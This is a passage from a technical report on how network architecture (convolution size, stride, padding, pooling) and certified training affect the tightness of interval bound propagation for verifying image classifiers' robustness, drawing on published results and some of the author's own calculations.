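The same condition appears in work on models that process text one token at a time and update a stored state at each step. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that propagating boxes through these steps adds no looseness when the update matrices are diagonal or have no negative entries. A diagonal matrix gives each value only one path. The paper's version of the condition also weights the paths by the radii of the inputs, so conflicting signs don't loosen the bounds where an input cannot change. In the first example above, IBP would be exact if only the two outer pixels could vary.

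### Tightness with random weights

Random weights almost never satisfy the condition, and Mao and colleagues calculate how far they fall short. Take two fully connected linear layers with d hidden neurons between them and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero. Each input reaches each output along d paths, one per hidden neuron. The absolute path weights add up to an amount proportional to d. The weights themselves have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum typically grows only like √d. Tightness, taken here as the ratio of the two average radii, is

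τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ 1.25/√d,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and 1.25 is √(π/2) rounded. With one hidden neuron the formula gives 1, since a single path has nothing to cancel with. With two it gives 0.79. With 500, roughly the size of CNN-7's hidden fully connected layer, it gives 0.056, so IBP's radius is about 18 times the optimal one.

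The formula contains neither the number of inputs nor the number of outputs, and the standard deviations of the weights cancel, so IBP initialisation cannot make the bounds tighter. Mao and colleagues confirmed this with untrained networks of different sizes. The robust loss computed with IBP stayed almost constant as they added neurons and fell slightly as they added layers, because the initialisation keeps interval widths steady. But tightness dropped by orders of magnitude in the same networks, so an interval can be narrow and still very loose.

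With ReLUs, computing the optimal box is intractable in general, so Mao and colleagues use a local version of tightness. If ε is small enough, no ReLU switches on or off anywhere in the input box, so the network is linear there. One can then delete the neurons that are off and compare the two matrix products as before. With random weights, half of the hidden neurons are off on average, which leaves d/2 paths instead of d and raises tightness by a factor of √2, to about 1.77/√d. This factor is exact only in the limit of many hidden neurons. In simulations on MNIST, the measured factor was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with the theoretical 1.414.

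In each layer, intervals grow faster than signals by a factor of √(n/π). For a fully connected layer, n = d, so this factor is √(d/π), the reciprocal of the tightness with ReLU, √(π/d). In a fully connected network with random weights, lost precision therefore accounts for all of the intervals' growth relative to signals after the first layer.

Mao and colleagues have formalised all their theorems and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

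Extra hidden neurons make exact bounds possible, but with random weights they make the bounds looser. Mao and colleagues also study a linear network that compresses d values into k and then reconstructs them, using random perpendicular directions. For large d, the output radius is about 0.64k times the input radius under IBP and about 0.80√k times for the optimal box. At k = 50, these factors are 32 and 5.6. If k equals d, however, the network can copy each value through its own hidden neuron. IBP is then exact because each value has only one path.

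### The loss compounds with depth

For L linear layers with random Gaussian weights, Mao and colleagues prove that tightness is at most τ(d_min)^⌊L/2⌋, where d_min is the size of the smallest hidden layer. With seven layers of 500 neurons each, this limit is 0.056³, or about 0.0002. The proof groups the layers in pairs and ignores cancellation between one pair and the next, so the true tightness can be much lower.

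A result by Krukowski and colleagues for random orthogonal matrices indicates how much lower. These matrices rotate or reflect the input without changing any distance, and any product of them is also orthogonal. For n neurons, the optimal radius therefore stays at about √(2n/π) times the input radius at any depth, while IBP multiplies the radius by this factor at every layer. After L layers the tightness is about (1.25/√n)^(L−1), which is 3 × 10⁻⁸ for seven layers of 500 neurons. The exponent is L − 1 instead of L/2 because every layer after the first loosens the bounds further.

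Xie and Alanwar give a case in which the true set stays small while the IBP box grows without limit. At each step, a two-dimensional state turns by 45 degrees, shrinks to 85% of its length and receives a new input of size at most ε. The state is never further than 4.7ε from zero. IBP does not account for the cancellation in the rotation, so it multiplies the old radius by 1.2 at each step. After 50 steps, the box's radius exceeds 22,000ε.

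Mao and colleagues varied the size and number of layers in untrained versions of CNN-7. Tightness fell polynomially with layer size and exponentially with depth, both with and without ReLUs, which broadly agrees with the theory.

### Two convolutions in a row

The formula for τ(d) applies to fully connected layers, where every input has the same number of paths to every output. In convolutions the number depends on where the pixel lies. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, counted these paths for a different purpose, to find out which pixels influence an output most. With stride 1, the counts come from convolving a kernel of ones with itself. For two kernels of length 3 the result is

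1, 2, 3, 2, 1.

The middle pixel connects to the output through all three hidden positions, and the pixel at each end through only one. In two dimensions, the number of paths from a pixel is the count for its row times the count for its column. Two 3×3 layers therefore connect an output to 25 pixels through 81 paths, including nine from the centre pixel and one from each corner. Every hidden channel has its own copy of these paths.

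Combining these counts with τ gives the tightness of two convolutions. The derivation and figures that follow are a calculation, not a published result. Write N_t for the number of paths from pixel t through one hidden channel, and c for the number of hidden channels. The pixel then has N_t·c paths to the output. No two of these share a weight, so they behave exactly like the paths through N_t·c neurons of a fully connected layer. IBP's radius is proportional to the total number of paths, and the optimal radius to the sum of their square roots:

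tightness ≈ (1.25/√c) · Σ√N_t / ΣN_t.

For 3×3 kernels, Σ√N_t is (1 + √2 + √3 + √2 + 1)² ≈ 43.0 and ΣN_t is 81, so the last factor is 0.53.

| Kernel size of both layers | Pixels reached | Paths per hidden channel | Tightness | With 64 hidden channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25/√c | 0.16 |
| 3×3 | 25 | 81 | 0.67/√c | 0.083 |
| 5×5 | 81 | 625 | 0.42/√c | 0.053 |
| 7×7 | 169 | 2,401 | 0.31/√c | 0.039 |

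These values are for linear layers, and a ReLU between the layers multiplies each value by about 1.41. The values apply only to stride 1, because larger strides leave fewer paths, and to outputs far enough from the border that padding doesn't affect them.

The only channel count that affects the tightness of the pair is the number of hidden channels, those between the two layers. Adding input channels to the first layer widens its intervals but doesn't change the pair's tightness, and neither does adding output channels to the second. Doubling the hidden channels makes the bounds 1.41 times looser. Going from 3×3 to 5×5 kernels in both layers makes them 1.57 times looser, about as much as multiplying the hidden channels by 2.5.

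Tightness falls less than fan-in alone would suggest. A 3×3 layer with c input channels has a fan-in of 9c, and a fully connected layer with that fan-in would have a tightness of 0.42/√c. The convolution's tightness is higher, at 0.67/√c, because most pixels have far fewer than nine paths per channel. If only one of the two layers has a large kernel, as when a 3×3 convolution follows a 1×1 convolution, every pixel has one path per channel and tightness is 1.25/√c, the same as for two 1×1 layers.

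Only part of the growth in interval width in a convolutional network is lost precision. A 3×3 layer with ReLU widens intervals relative to the signals by a factor of 1.69·√c. In the second of two such layers, looseness accounts for a factor of 1.06·√c. The remaining factor of 1.59 is real, because an attacker can change 25 pixels in the patch that affects an output after two layers, compared with 9 after one.

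### What the choice of layers costs in precision

With 64 channels, one 5×5 layer has a Kaiming gain of 22.6, and two 3×3 layers have a gain of 183. IBP is exact for the single layer, but the pair, with a ReLU in the middle, has a tightness of 0.118. Its optimal box therefore grows by a factor of only 183 · 0.118 ≈ 21.6, about the same as for the single layer.

The optimal boxes of the two designs are almost equally wide, with a ratio of 0.96 for any number of channels large enough for the approximations to hold. Almost all of the eightfold difference in the width of IBP's intervals is therefore due to lost precision. Replacing a 5×5 kernel with two 3×3 kernels makes the network harder for IBP to bound, without making its outputs much more sensitive to an attacker who controls the same inputs.

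IBP is exact for a depthwise 3×3 layer followed by a 1×1 layer, on any input box, even with a ReLU between them and a large ε. Each input value has exactly one path to each output, through the one hidden channel that reads it. The hidden values that the 1×1 layer combines come from separate channels, so they share no inputs and can vary independently. The block's gain of about 7.6 is therefore real growth. Stacking two such blocks makes the bounds loose again, because a value can then pass from one channel to another through any of the channels in between.

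Two consecutive depthwise 3×3 layers, with no channel mixing, have a tightness of 0.61 before ReLU correction. Patch overlap causes all of this loss of tightness, since each path has only one hidden channel. With 64 ordinary channels, tightness was 0.083, so in standard convolutions the channel count reduces tightness much more than the overlap does.

### Where the theory applies

For a small three-layer convolutional network, Mao and colleagues could check local tightness against exact values, computed by mixed-integer linear programming, which accounts for every possible combination of ReLU states. On MNIST, with training at ε = 0.05, the average relative error was below 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, it stayed below 0.3% for a network trained on adversarial examples. For one trained with IBP, the local measure was consistently about 1.2% too high.

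The CIFAR-10 check covers the smaller standard perturbation of 2/255, but it is not evidence about the larger one, 8/255. Mao and colleagues describe the error as low even at a large perturbation of 0.01, which they say is above 8/255. In fact, 8/255 is 0.031, about three times as large as 0.01.

The local measure needs a small ε because it assumes that no neuron is unstable. Mao and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and perturbations the field usually considers, but those networks are mostly trained to be verifiable. In an untrained CNN-7 at ε = 8/255, the intervals are many times wider than the signals by the third convolution, so most contain zero. The formulas for random weights are exact or nearly exact for an infinitesimal perturbation of such a network, but at ε = 8/255 they are at best a rough guide to its tightness.

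The figures in the table also assume random weights, so they describe only the starting point of training. Training correlates the weights of successive layers, and IBP training in particular can raise tightness far above its starting value. The comparison of paths remains valid for any weights and takes little compute for a trained network. Xie and Alanwar make it for the margin, dividing the amount by which IBP lowers the margin at a small ε by ε times the sum of the margin's absolute gradients. Each path weight is now a product of local derivatives, and the gradient for an input coordinate is the sum of the weights of its paths. As ε approaches zero, the ratio therefore approaches the sum of the absolute path weights divided by the sum of the absolute gradients. A ratio of 1 means that IBP is exact for small perturbations of that input, and a ratio of 100 means that it overstates the drop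 in the margin a hundredfold.

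## What do stride, padding and pooling change?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) loses precision when an input reaches an output along several paths whose weights have opposite signs. Stride affects the number of these paths because it sets how many pixels neighbouring patches share. Padding affects the number of paths at the border of the image, and pooling adds another layer in which paths can meet.

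### Stride and shared pixels

In the running example, a layer with kernel (1, −2, 1) feeds a layer with kernel (1, 1), and every pixel has radius 0.1. With stride 1 in the first layer, IBP computes a radius of 0.8 and the true radius is 0.4. With stride 3, the two hidden values depend on pixels 1 to 3 and pixels 4 to 6, so the final output is

x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2x₅ + x₆.

IBP still computes a radius of 0.8 because the weights are the same. That is now also the true radius, because each pixel has a single path to the output, so its contributions can't cancel.

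The bound became exact at stride 3 because the true output radius doubled. The interval still reaches −0.8, so a proof that fails for that reason at stride 1 also fails at stride 3, but at stride 3 some permitted image does push the output that low.

An intermediate stride can tighten or loosen the bound, depending on the weights. With stride 2, the patches share only pixel 3, which has a weight of 1 in both, so the bound is exact. If the second kernel is (1, −1), the two contributions of pixel 3 cancel, and IBP computes a radius of 0.8 when the true radius is 0.6. The bound for that pair of kernels was exact at stride 1. To rule out such cancellation for all weights, the stride must be at least as large as the kernel, and even then this holds only within one channel.

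The path-counting method used earlier for stride 1 gives an average effect for random weights. The table shows the results for two 3×3 linear layers with c hidden channels, calculated for this report rather than taken from published work.

| Stride of the first layer | Paths from the pixels in one row | Pixels reached | Tightness | With 64 hidden channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 25 | 0.67/√c | 0.083 |
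| 2 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 49 | 0.95/√c | 0.119 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 81 | 1.25/√c | 0.157 |

Each hidden channel has 81 paths at every stride, so the IBP radius is the same in all three rows. The true radius is 1.42 times as large at stride 2 as at stride 1, and 1.88 times as large at stride 3. At stride 3 and above, the windows no longer overlap, so the remaining looseness comes from the channels. With 64 channels, IBP still overstates the radius about sixfold.

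The second layer's stride only determines which outputs that layer computes, so it does not affect these figures, but it does affect the next layer. If the next layer is fully connected, stride also narrows its intervals, because it has fewer inputs to add up. Without the stride of 2 in its third layer, CNN-7 would pass 32×32 maps to its hidden fully connected layer instead of 16×16 maps, which would raise the fan-in from 32,768 to 131,072 and the Kaiming gain from 102 to 204. Smaller maps also save memory.

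Experiments with attacks are consistent with the idea that early strides make a network more sensitive. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2022) compares versions of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. With average pooling and a stride of 2 in all four stages, the network correctly classified 49.1% of test images under a 20-step gradient attack. With a stride of 1 in the first two stages, it correctly classified 55.4%. These figures measure accuracy under that attack, not certified accuracy. Accuracy on unperturbed images also rose, from 78.5% to 84.1%, so part of the gain under attack may come from a better classifier.

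### Why older verified networks use 4×4 kernels

Image classifiers usually have kernels of odd size, but many networks in verification papers have 4×4 kernels with stride 2. Two of the three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained have such layers. According to Morawiecki and colleagues, the small network starts with one, and the medium network alternates 3×3 layers of stride 1 with 4×4 layers of stride 2.

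The likely reason is the rounding in the formula for output size. For a 32×32 map with padding 1, stride 2 and a 3×3 kernel, (32 + 2 − 3)/2 is 15.5, which rounds down to 15, and adding 1 gives 16 outputs per row. For a 4×4 kernel, (32 + 2 − 4)/2 is exactly 15, which also gives 16 outputs. The rounding does no harm in a forward pass, because the 3×3 kernel only misses the last column of zeros.

Rounding in the size formula can cause trouble for a verifier that works backwards. A dual verifier replaces the search for the worst image with a second optimisation problem in which every feasible solution gives a valid bound. To evaluate this problem, the verifier runs the layers in reverse, so it must recover the input size of each strided convolution. Without a correction for rounding, the reversed size formula gives 15·2 + 3 − 2 = 31 for the 3×3 kernel, one less than the true size of 32, though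 it gives the correct size for the 4×4 kernel.

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) report that the software for Wong and Kolter's dual verifier, which they wanted to use for training, could not handle their 3×3 layers with stride 2. They switched to 4×4 kernels and padded their face photographs with zeros to 192×192, so that four stride-2 layers could each halve the size without a remainder. With ordinary training, the modified networks were about as accurate as the originals.

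IBP only runs forwards, so it doesn't have this difficulty, and the large network of Gowal and colleagues uses a 3×3 kernel with stride 2. A 4×4 kernel would make the IBP bounds looser. It raises the fan-in from 9c to 16c, which makes the Kaiming gain a third larger. If a 3×3 layer follows, the same path count as above gives the pair a tightness of 0.81/√c with the 4×4 kernel and 0.95/√c with the 3×3 one.

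Gaps in verifiers' layer support still influence network architecture. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) verified a decoder that reconstructs images sent over a radio link. The original decoder enlarged its feature maps with transposed convolutions, which spread each value over a patch. The verifier α-CROWN does not support these natively, so they replaced each transposed convolution with a step that copies every value to neighbouring positions, followed by an ordinary convolution. After retraining, the decoder lost at most 0.35 decibels of image quality.

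### Padding at the border

Layers usually pad with zeros, but they can also repeat the edge pixel (replicate), mirror the pixels next to the edge (reflect), or continue with pixels from the opposite side (circular). The table shows the first output of the kernel (1, −2, 1) on a row of five pixels with radius 0.1. The last column is for a verifier that treats padding as a separate layer before the convolution.

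| Padding | First output | True radius | IBP radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −2x₁ + x₂ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Replicate | −x₁ + x₂ | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reflect | −2x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Circular | x₅ − 2x₁ + x₂ | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Replicate padding doubles the radius that IBP computes because the padding layer copies the first pixel, and IBP treats the copy as independent of the original although the two are always equal. Merging the padding and the convolution into one affine layer fixes this. The weights 1 and −2 on the first pixel then sum to −1 before IBP takes absolute values, and the radius is 0.2. The copying step that Le and colleagues introduced would cause the same problem under IBP, but α-CROWN avoids it by tracking linear relations and composing such steps exactly.

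Reflect padding adds no looseness to the IBP bounds in the table only because both weights on the second pixel are positive. With the kernel (−1, 0, 1), which subtracts a pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour, the first output would always be −x₂ + x₂ = 0, but IBP would give it a radius of 0.2.

Circular padding is the simplest case. Every output uses the full set of weights, so all outputs, including those at the border, have the same radius. If the row is at least as long as the kernel, no patch contains both a pixel and its copy. But circular padding can make the classifier worse. *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compares the four modes in ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, zero padding gave the best accuracy, beating circular padding by 0.16 percentage points with 3×3 kernels and 0.87 points with 7×7 kernels. After training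 on adversarial examples, circular padding was the worst mode by a large margin at every kernel size, and replicate or reflect padding did better than zero padding.

### How far the border effect spreads

Suppose all nine weights of a 3×3 kernel are equal and the padding is one row of zeros on each side. An output in the corner of the map uses four of the nine weights, so its radius is 4/9 of the radius in the middle. An output elsewhere on the edge uses six, so its radius is 6/9 of the radius in the middle. The next layer takes these narrower intervals as input, so the narrowing spreads one position inwards with every layer of stride 1. The table gives each radius as a fraction of the radius in the middle.

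| 3×3 layers | Corner | Edge | One position in from the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

With random weights, the same fractions hold for the average radius, because the ReLUs halve it everywhere alike.

In an untrained CNN-7 on 32×32 images, the border effect reaches most positions in the last feature maps. After five convolutions, it extends four positions in from the top and left edges of the 16×16 maps, but only three from the bottom and right. The difference arises because the strided layer's output size is rounded down, so its kernel never covers the last row and column of zero padding. Only 81 of the 256 positions keep their full average width. Most of the others lose little, and the mean over the whole map falls by about 18%.

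Zero padding narrows the true range and the interval by roughly the same proportion. Two 3×3 layers have a tightness of 0.67/√c in the middle of the map and 0.73/√c in the corner, even though the corner's IBP radius is only 31% as large. Signals also shrink towards the border, but less than intervals do. In the first layer, with random weights, a corner output has about two thirds of the signal size and four ninths of the interval width of an output in the middle.

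### Stride and padding in norm bounds

Much of the work on robust convolutions uses the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer can increase the Euclidean length of a change in its input, measured across all positions and channels. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) computed it on zero-padded 32×32 maps for random kernels with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and weights with a standard deviation of 1.

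| Kernel | Stride 1 | Stride 2 | Stride 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 49.35 | 38.14 | 31.93 |
| 5×5 | 81.55 | 60.90 | 50.94 |
| 7×7 | 112.94 | 86.51 | 70.67 |

The spectral norm falls as the stride grows, but the IBP gain does not change. For the 3×3 kernel, the absolute weights of a filter sum to about 460 on average at every stride. At stride 1, one input value can affect nine positions of the output, and all nine changes add to the Euclidean length that the spectral norm measures. At stride 4, the 3×3 patches no longer touch, and each value affects at most one position. IBP bounds each output separately, so its gain doesn't depend on how many outputs an input value affects.

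A norm bound is therefore a poor substitute for an interval when the attacker may change every input value by up to ε. The input has 65,536 values, so the corners of the resulting box are a Euclidean distance of 256ε from its centre. With a norm of 49.35, this bounds the change in any single output at about 12,600ε, while IBP bounds it at about 460ε. A norm bound is more natural when the attacker's limit is a Euclidean distance.

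Exact norms take a lot of computation for large images, so Grishina and colleagues derive an upper bound that depends only on the kernel and the stride. For the 3×3 kernel, their bound is 4% too high at stride 1, 22% too high at stride 2, and exact at stride 4. For strided layers, the method first enlarges the kernel with zeros until its size is a multiple of the stride, so a 4×4 kernel with stride 2 needs none. They found that adding many zeros makes the bound less accurate. A 5×5 kernel with stride 4 grows to 8×8, and its bound is 55% too high. An older bound that ignores the stride can be even less accurate. For the first layer of a trained ResNet18, which has a 7×7 kernel and stride 2, the older bound is 3.5 times the true norm, compared with 1.8 times for the new one.

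Their bound holds for both zero and circular padding. The exact norm is easier to calculate with circular padding, because a Fourier transform splits the layer's matrix into small independent blocks. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) uses the circular calculation to bound the norm of a zero-padded layer, with a correction that depends on the size of the kernel relative to the image.

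### Average pooling

A pooling layer shrinks a feature map by replacing each small window, often 2×2, with a single value. Average pooling takes the mean, which is an affine operation with positive weights that sum to 1. The output radius is therefore the mean of the input radii, and if they are all equal, the radius stays the same. An extra strided convolution would also shrink the map, but with 64 channels and Kaiming weights it would widen the intervals by a factor of 13.54. Giving an existing convolution a larger stride shrinks the map without adding this widening.

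Average pooling can still make the bounds looser. In the running example, averaging the two neighbouring outputs gives a true radius of 0.2, but IBP computes 0.4. For a random 3×3 convolution followed directly by 2×2 average pooling, the path count gives a tightness of 0.65 for any number of channels. The pooling narrows the true range by about a third but does not narrow the IBP bounds.

The verifier can avoid loosening the bounds by merging the convolution and the average pooling into one layer, but only if there is no ReLU between them. For example, a 3×3 convolution followed by 2×2 average pooling with stride 2 is the same function as a single 4×4 convolution with stride 2, and IBP is exact for that layer. Between the pooling layer and the next convolution, IBP loses no tightness if the pooling windows don't overlap, because each value pooled then belongs to one window and has a single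 path to each output of the next convolution.

Averaging has a much larger effect on random noise than on interval bounds. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that averaging divides the variance of independent Gaussian noise by the number of values in the window, which is four for a 2×2 window. But if an attacker raises all four values by the same amount, their average rises by that amount too, and the interval bounds must include this case.

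### Max pooling

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window. Raising one input never lowers the maximum, which is the only property needed to compute interval bounds. If the inputs have lower bounds lᵢ and upper bounds uᵢ, the output interval is [max lᵢ, max uᵢ]. This is exact when the inputs vary independently, and it is never wider than the widest input interval. *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless calls max pooling non-monotonic and lists it as a gap in IBP.

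As before, overlapping patches make the outputs dependent. In the running example, the first two outputs of (1, −2, 1) each range over [−0.4, 0.4], so IBP gives the same interval for their maximum. But the two outputs cannot both be below −0.2, so the true interval is [−0.2, 0.4], with radius 0.3 instead of 0.4.

Max pooling is harder for linear-relaxation methods, which bound each neuron by linear functions of other neurons. The maximum is not linear, so the verifier needs a linear function that lies above it everywhere in the box and another that lies below. *CNN-Cert* (2018) derives an early pair of such functions. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose a simpler pair, called MaxLin. Let x₁ be the input with the largest upper bound u₁, and let u₂ be the second largest upper bound. If l₁ ≥ u₂,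 the maximum is always x₁. Otherwise the upper function is

u₂ + (x₁ − l₁)·(u₁ − u₂)/(u₁ − l₁),

and the lower function is the input whose interval has the highest midpoint.

When two inputs tie for the largest upper bound, as the two outputs in the example do, u₁ − u₂ is zero and the upper function is a constant, here 0.4. It no longer depends on the pixels, so the verifier has only a plain interval's upper bound.

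MaxLin could prove safety for clearly larger values of ε than its predecessors could. On a five-layer MNIST network, the largest ε it could prove safe averaged 0.0271 over ten images, compared with 0.0129 for CNN-Cert. This 110.6% gain was the largest in the comparison. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 network, the average rose from 0.00115 to 0.00169, which is still less than half a brightness step in an 8-bit image and far below the 2/255 usually tested.

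Bai and colleagues instead rewrite the maximum with ReLUs, using max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) once for each value in the window. This suits a verifier that tracks relations between values, but it would be a mistake under IBP, which treats the two occurrences of b as independent. For two inputs in [−0.4, 0.4], IBP would then give [−0.4, 1.2], while taking the maximum directly gives [−0.4, 0.4].

On a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.0024, CAPM verified 87.5% of the correctly classified images, compared with 25% for DeepPoly, a linear-relaxation method, and 26% for PRIMA, which bounds groups of neurons together. On a small, normally trained MNIST network at ε = 0.03, PRIMA verified more images than CAPM (79% compared with 65%), but CAPM was about 200 times faster. DeepPoly also verified more images than CAPM on the largest MNIST network. Bai and colleagues report low scores for α,β-CROWN, which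 won the annual competition from 2021 to 2024, but they counted every image that needed its search procedure as unverified because the search took too much memory or time. Those scores are therefore a poor measure of its precision.

These rules are also harder to prove correct. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes a tool that checks whether a verifier's rule for a layer is sound. Checking max pooling took about 50 times as long for DeepPoly as for IBP, and about 90 times as long for DeepZ, a verifier that tracks relations through shared noise terms. Checking average pooling was quick for all three.

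Later theory explains part of the difficulty. A relaxation that handles one ReLU at a time cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) starts from this earlier result and shows that relaxing several neurons together can give exact bounds for a simple network that computes the maximum of any number of inputs.

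*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends Reluplex, an early exact verifier, to convolutional and pooling layers, and reports experiments on MNIST.

It is unclear whether max pooling makes a network more robust. In the ResNet18 experiments on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling withstood the attack more often than those with max pooling, by 1.8 percentage points with a stride of 2 in every stage and by 2.5 points with a stride of 1 in the first two. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) reports that replacing max pooling with strided convolutions lowered accuracy under a single-step gradient attack in several types of network. Strong attacks provide better evidence than single-step ones, but neither experiment measured how many images a verifier could prove robust.

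## How does training change the effect of architecture?

Random weights almost never have the signs that would make interval bound propagation (IBP) exact, so extra channels and layers loosen the bounds of an untrained network. Certified training, which minimises either a bound on the worst-case loss or an estimate of that loss, changes those signs. This can make IBP almost exact, but the network then classifies fewer images correctly. Certified training also changes which architectures do best.

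### How training tightens the bounds

The same function can have loose or exact bounds, depending on the kernels that compute it. In the running example, with kernels (1, −2, 1) and (1, 1) and pixels of radius 0.1, IBP gives the output twice its true radius. With no ReLU between the layers, the kernels (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1) compute the same function, x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄. Each hidden value then has a radius of 0.2, so IBP gives the output a radius of 0.4, which is exact.

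These two pairs of kernels give the same output for every image, so ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them, but IBP training does. For each training image, it calculates the loss from the lowest margin that IBP allows for the correct class instead of the actual margin. This lowest margin is the centre of an interval minus its radius. In a linear network, the centre depends on the signed sum of the path weights and the radius on the sum of their absolute values. If a pixel has path weights of −2 and 1, changing them to −1 and 0 doesn't change the output but cuts the pixel's contribution to the radius by two thirds. Such changes lower the loss and move the weights towards the pattern in which all paths from an input to an output agree in sign. Switching neurons off also helps, because it removes whole paths.

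Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks. They show that a small gradient step to reduce the gap between the IBP loss and the loss on unperturbed images cannot lower tightness. The proof needs two strong assumptions. Tightness must be the same for every pair of input and output, and the entries of the network's overall matrix must respond to changes in the weights much less, relative to their size, than the corresponding IBP entries do. If the absolute entries in each row of the overall matrix sum to at most 1, a response one fifth as strong is small enough. The second assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence.

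### What tight bounds cost in accuracy

Mao and colleagues measured tightness on CIFAR-10 after five kinds of training, using the same four-layer convolutional network each time:

- Adversarial training searches the box around each image for a perturbed image with a high loss and trains on that image. It computes no bounds.
- COLT trains the network layer by layer, combining such attacks with bounds that are more precise than IBP's.
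- IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak penalty based on IBP bounds.
- SABR uses an attack to find a bad image, then applies IBP to a small box around it instead of the full box.
- IBP training applies IBP to the full box.

In the table, accuracy refers to unperturbed images, and the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

| Training | ε | Tightness | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
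|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

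At ε = 2/255, the radius IBP computes is about 1.2 times the optimal one after IBP training, 5.5 times after SABR and 1,000 times after adversarial training. For both values of ε, each method that gives tighter bounds also gives lower accuracy. This is consistent with the sign conditions for exact bounds, which leave little room for different classes to depend on the same pixels in different ways.

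Certified accuracy does not follow tightness in the same way. At ε = 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy in the table with a tightness of only 0.033. This is possible because certified accuracy here is measured with MN-BaB, a complete verifier that can prove many properties that IBP cannot.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that retrains the main methods with shared code and tuned settings, shows that IBP and MN-BaB can certify very different shares of the test images on the same network. Its best network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 was trained with MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. On this network, IBP certified 0.62% of the test images and MN-BaB certified 64.41%. On the network trained with plain IBP, IBP certified 54.22% and MN-BaB certified 55.99%. Across the training methods compared, certified accuracy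 at small ε rose as tightness fell, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0.

Tightness matters more for larger perturbations. Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer network with values of ε from 0.00001 to 0.05. The higher tightness from IBP-based training lowered certified accuracy for values up to 0.005 but raised it for values of 0.01 and above. The two usual test values, 2/255 (0.008) and 8/255 (0.031), lie on either side of 0.01. In the CTBENCH comparison, too, the networks trained for a large ε had much higher tightness, and the loosest of them was not necessarily the best.

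The size of the box that training propagates affects tightness more than ε itself does. SABR propagates a small box whose side is a fraction λ of the full box's side. Mao and colleagues found that tightness depends mainly on the product λε, so SABR with λ = 0.5 at ε = 8/255 should give roughly the same tightness as full IBP training at 4/255. For a seven-layer network at ε = 2/255, reducing λ from 1 improved both ordinary and certified accuracy until tightness fell below 0.5, at λ = 0.4. A designer can therefore trade tightness for accuracy without changing the architecture.

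### More layers or more channels

Mao and colleagues first tested how the number of layers affects IBP training. They trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. Using training images separates how well a network can fit the data under IBP's constraints from how well it handles new images.

This share peaked at 7 layers and then dropped, although a deeper network can in principle represent more functions. Tightness fell quickly up to 7 layers and then rose. Mao and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of stronger constraints on the weights. With random weights, tightness falls exponentially with the number of layers, so training has to remove more looseness from a deeper network, which restricts the function more.

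They then varied the number of channels from 0.5 to 16 times that of CNN-7, the standard seven-layer network. Each increase raised the share of training images that were certified, though by less each time, and tightness fell only gradually.

Finally, they trained larger versions of CNN-7 with several methods and certified the test images with MN-BaB. The table shows the results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a collection of 64×64 photographs. The last column gives the standard deviation across three training runs of the standard network in the CTBENCH experiments, as a rough measure of chance variation.

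| Data and ε | Training | Channels | Certified accuracy, standard (%) | Certified accuracy, more channels (%) | Change | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | ×4 | 93.26 | 93.35 | +0.09 | 0.10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | ×4 | 93.38 | 93.85 | +0.47 | 0.06 |
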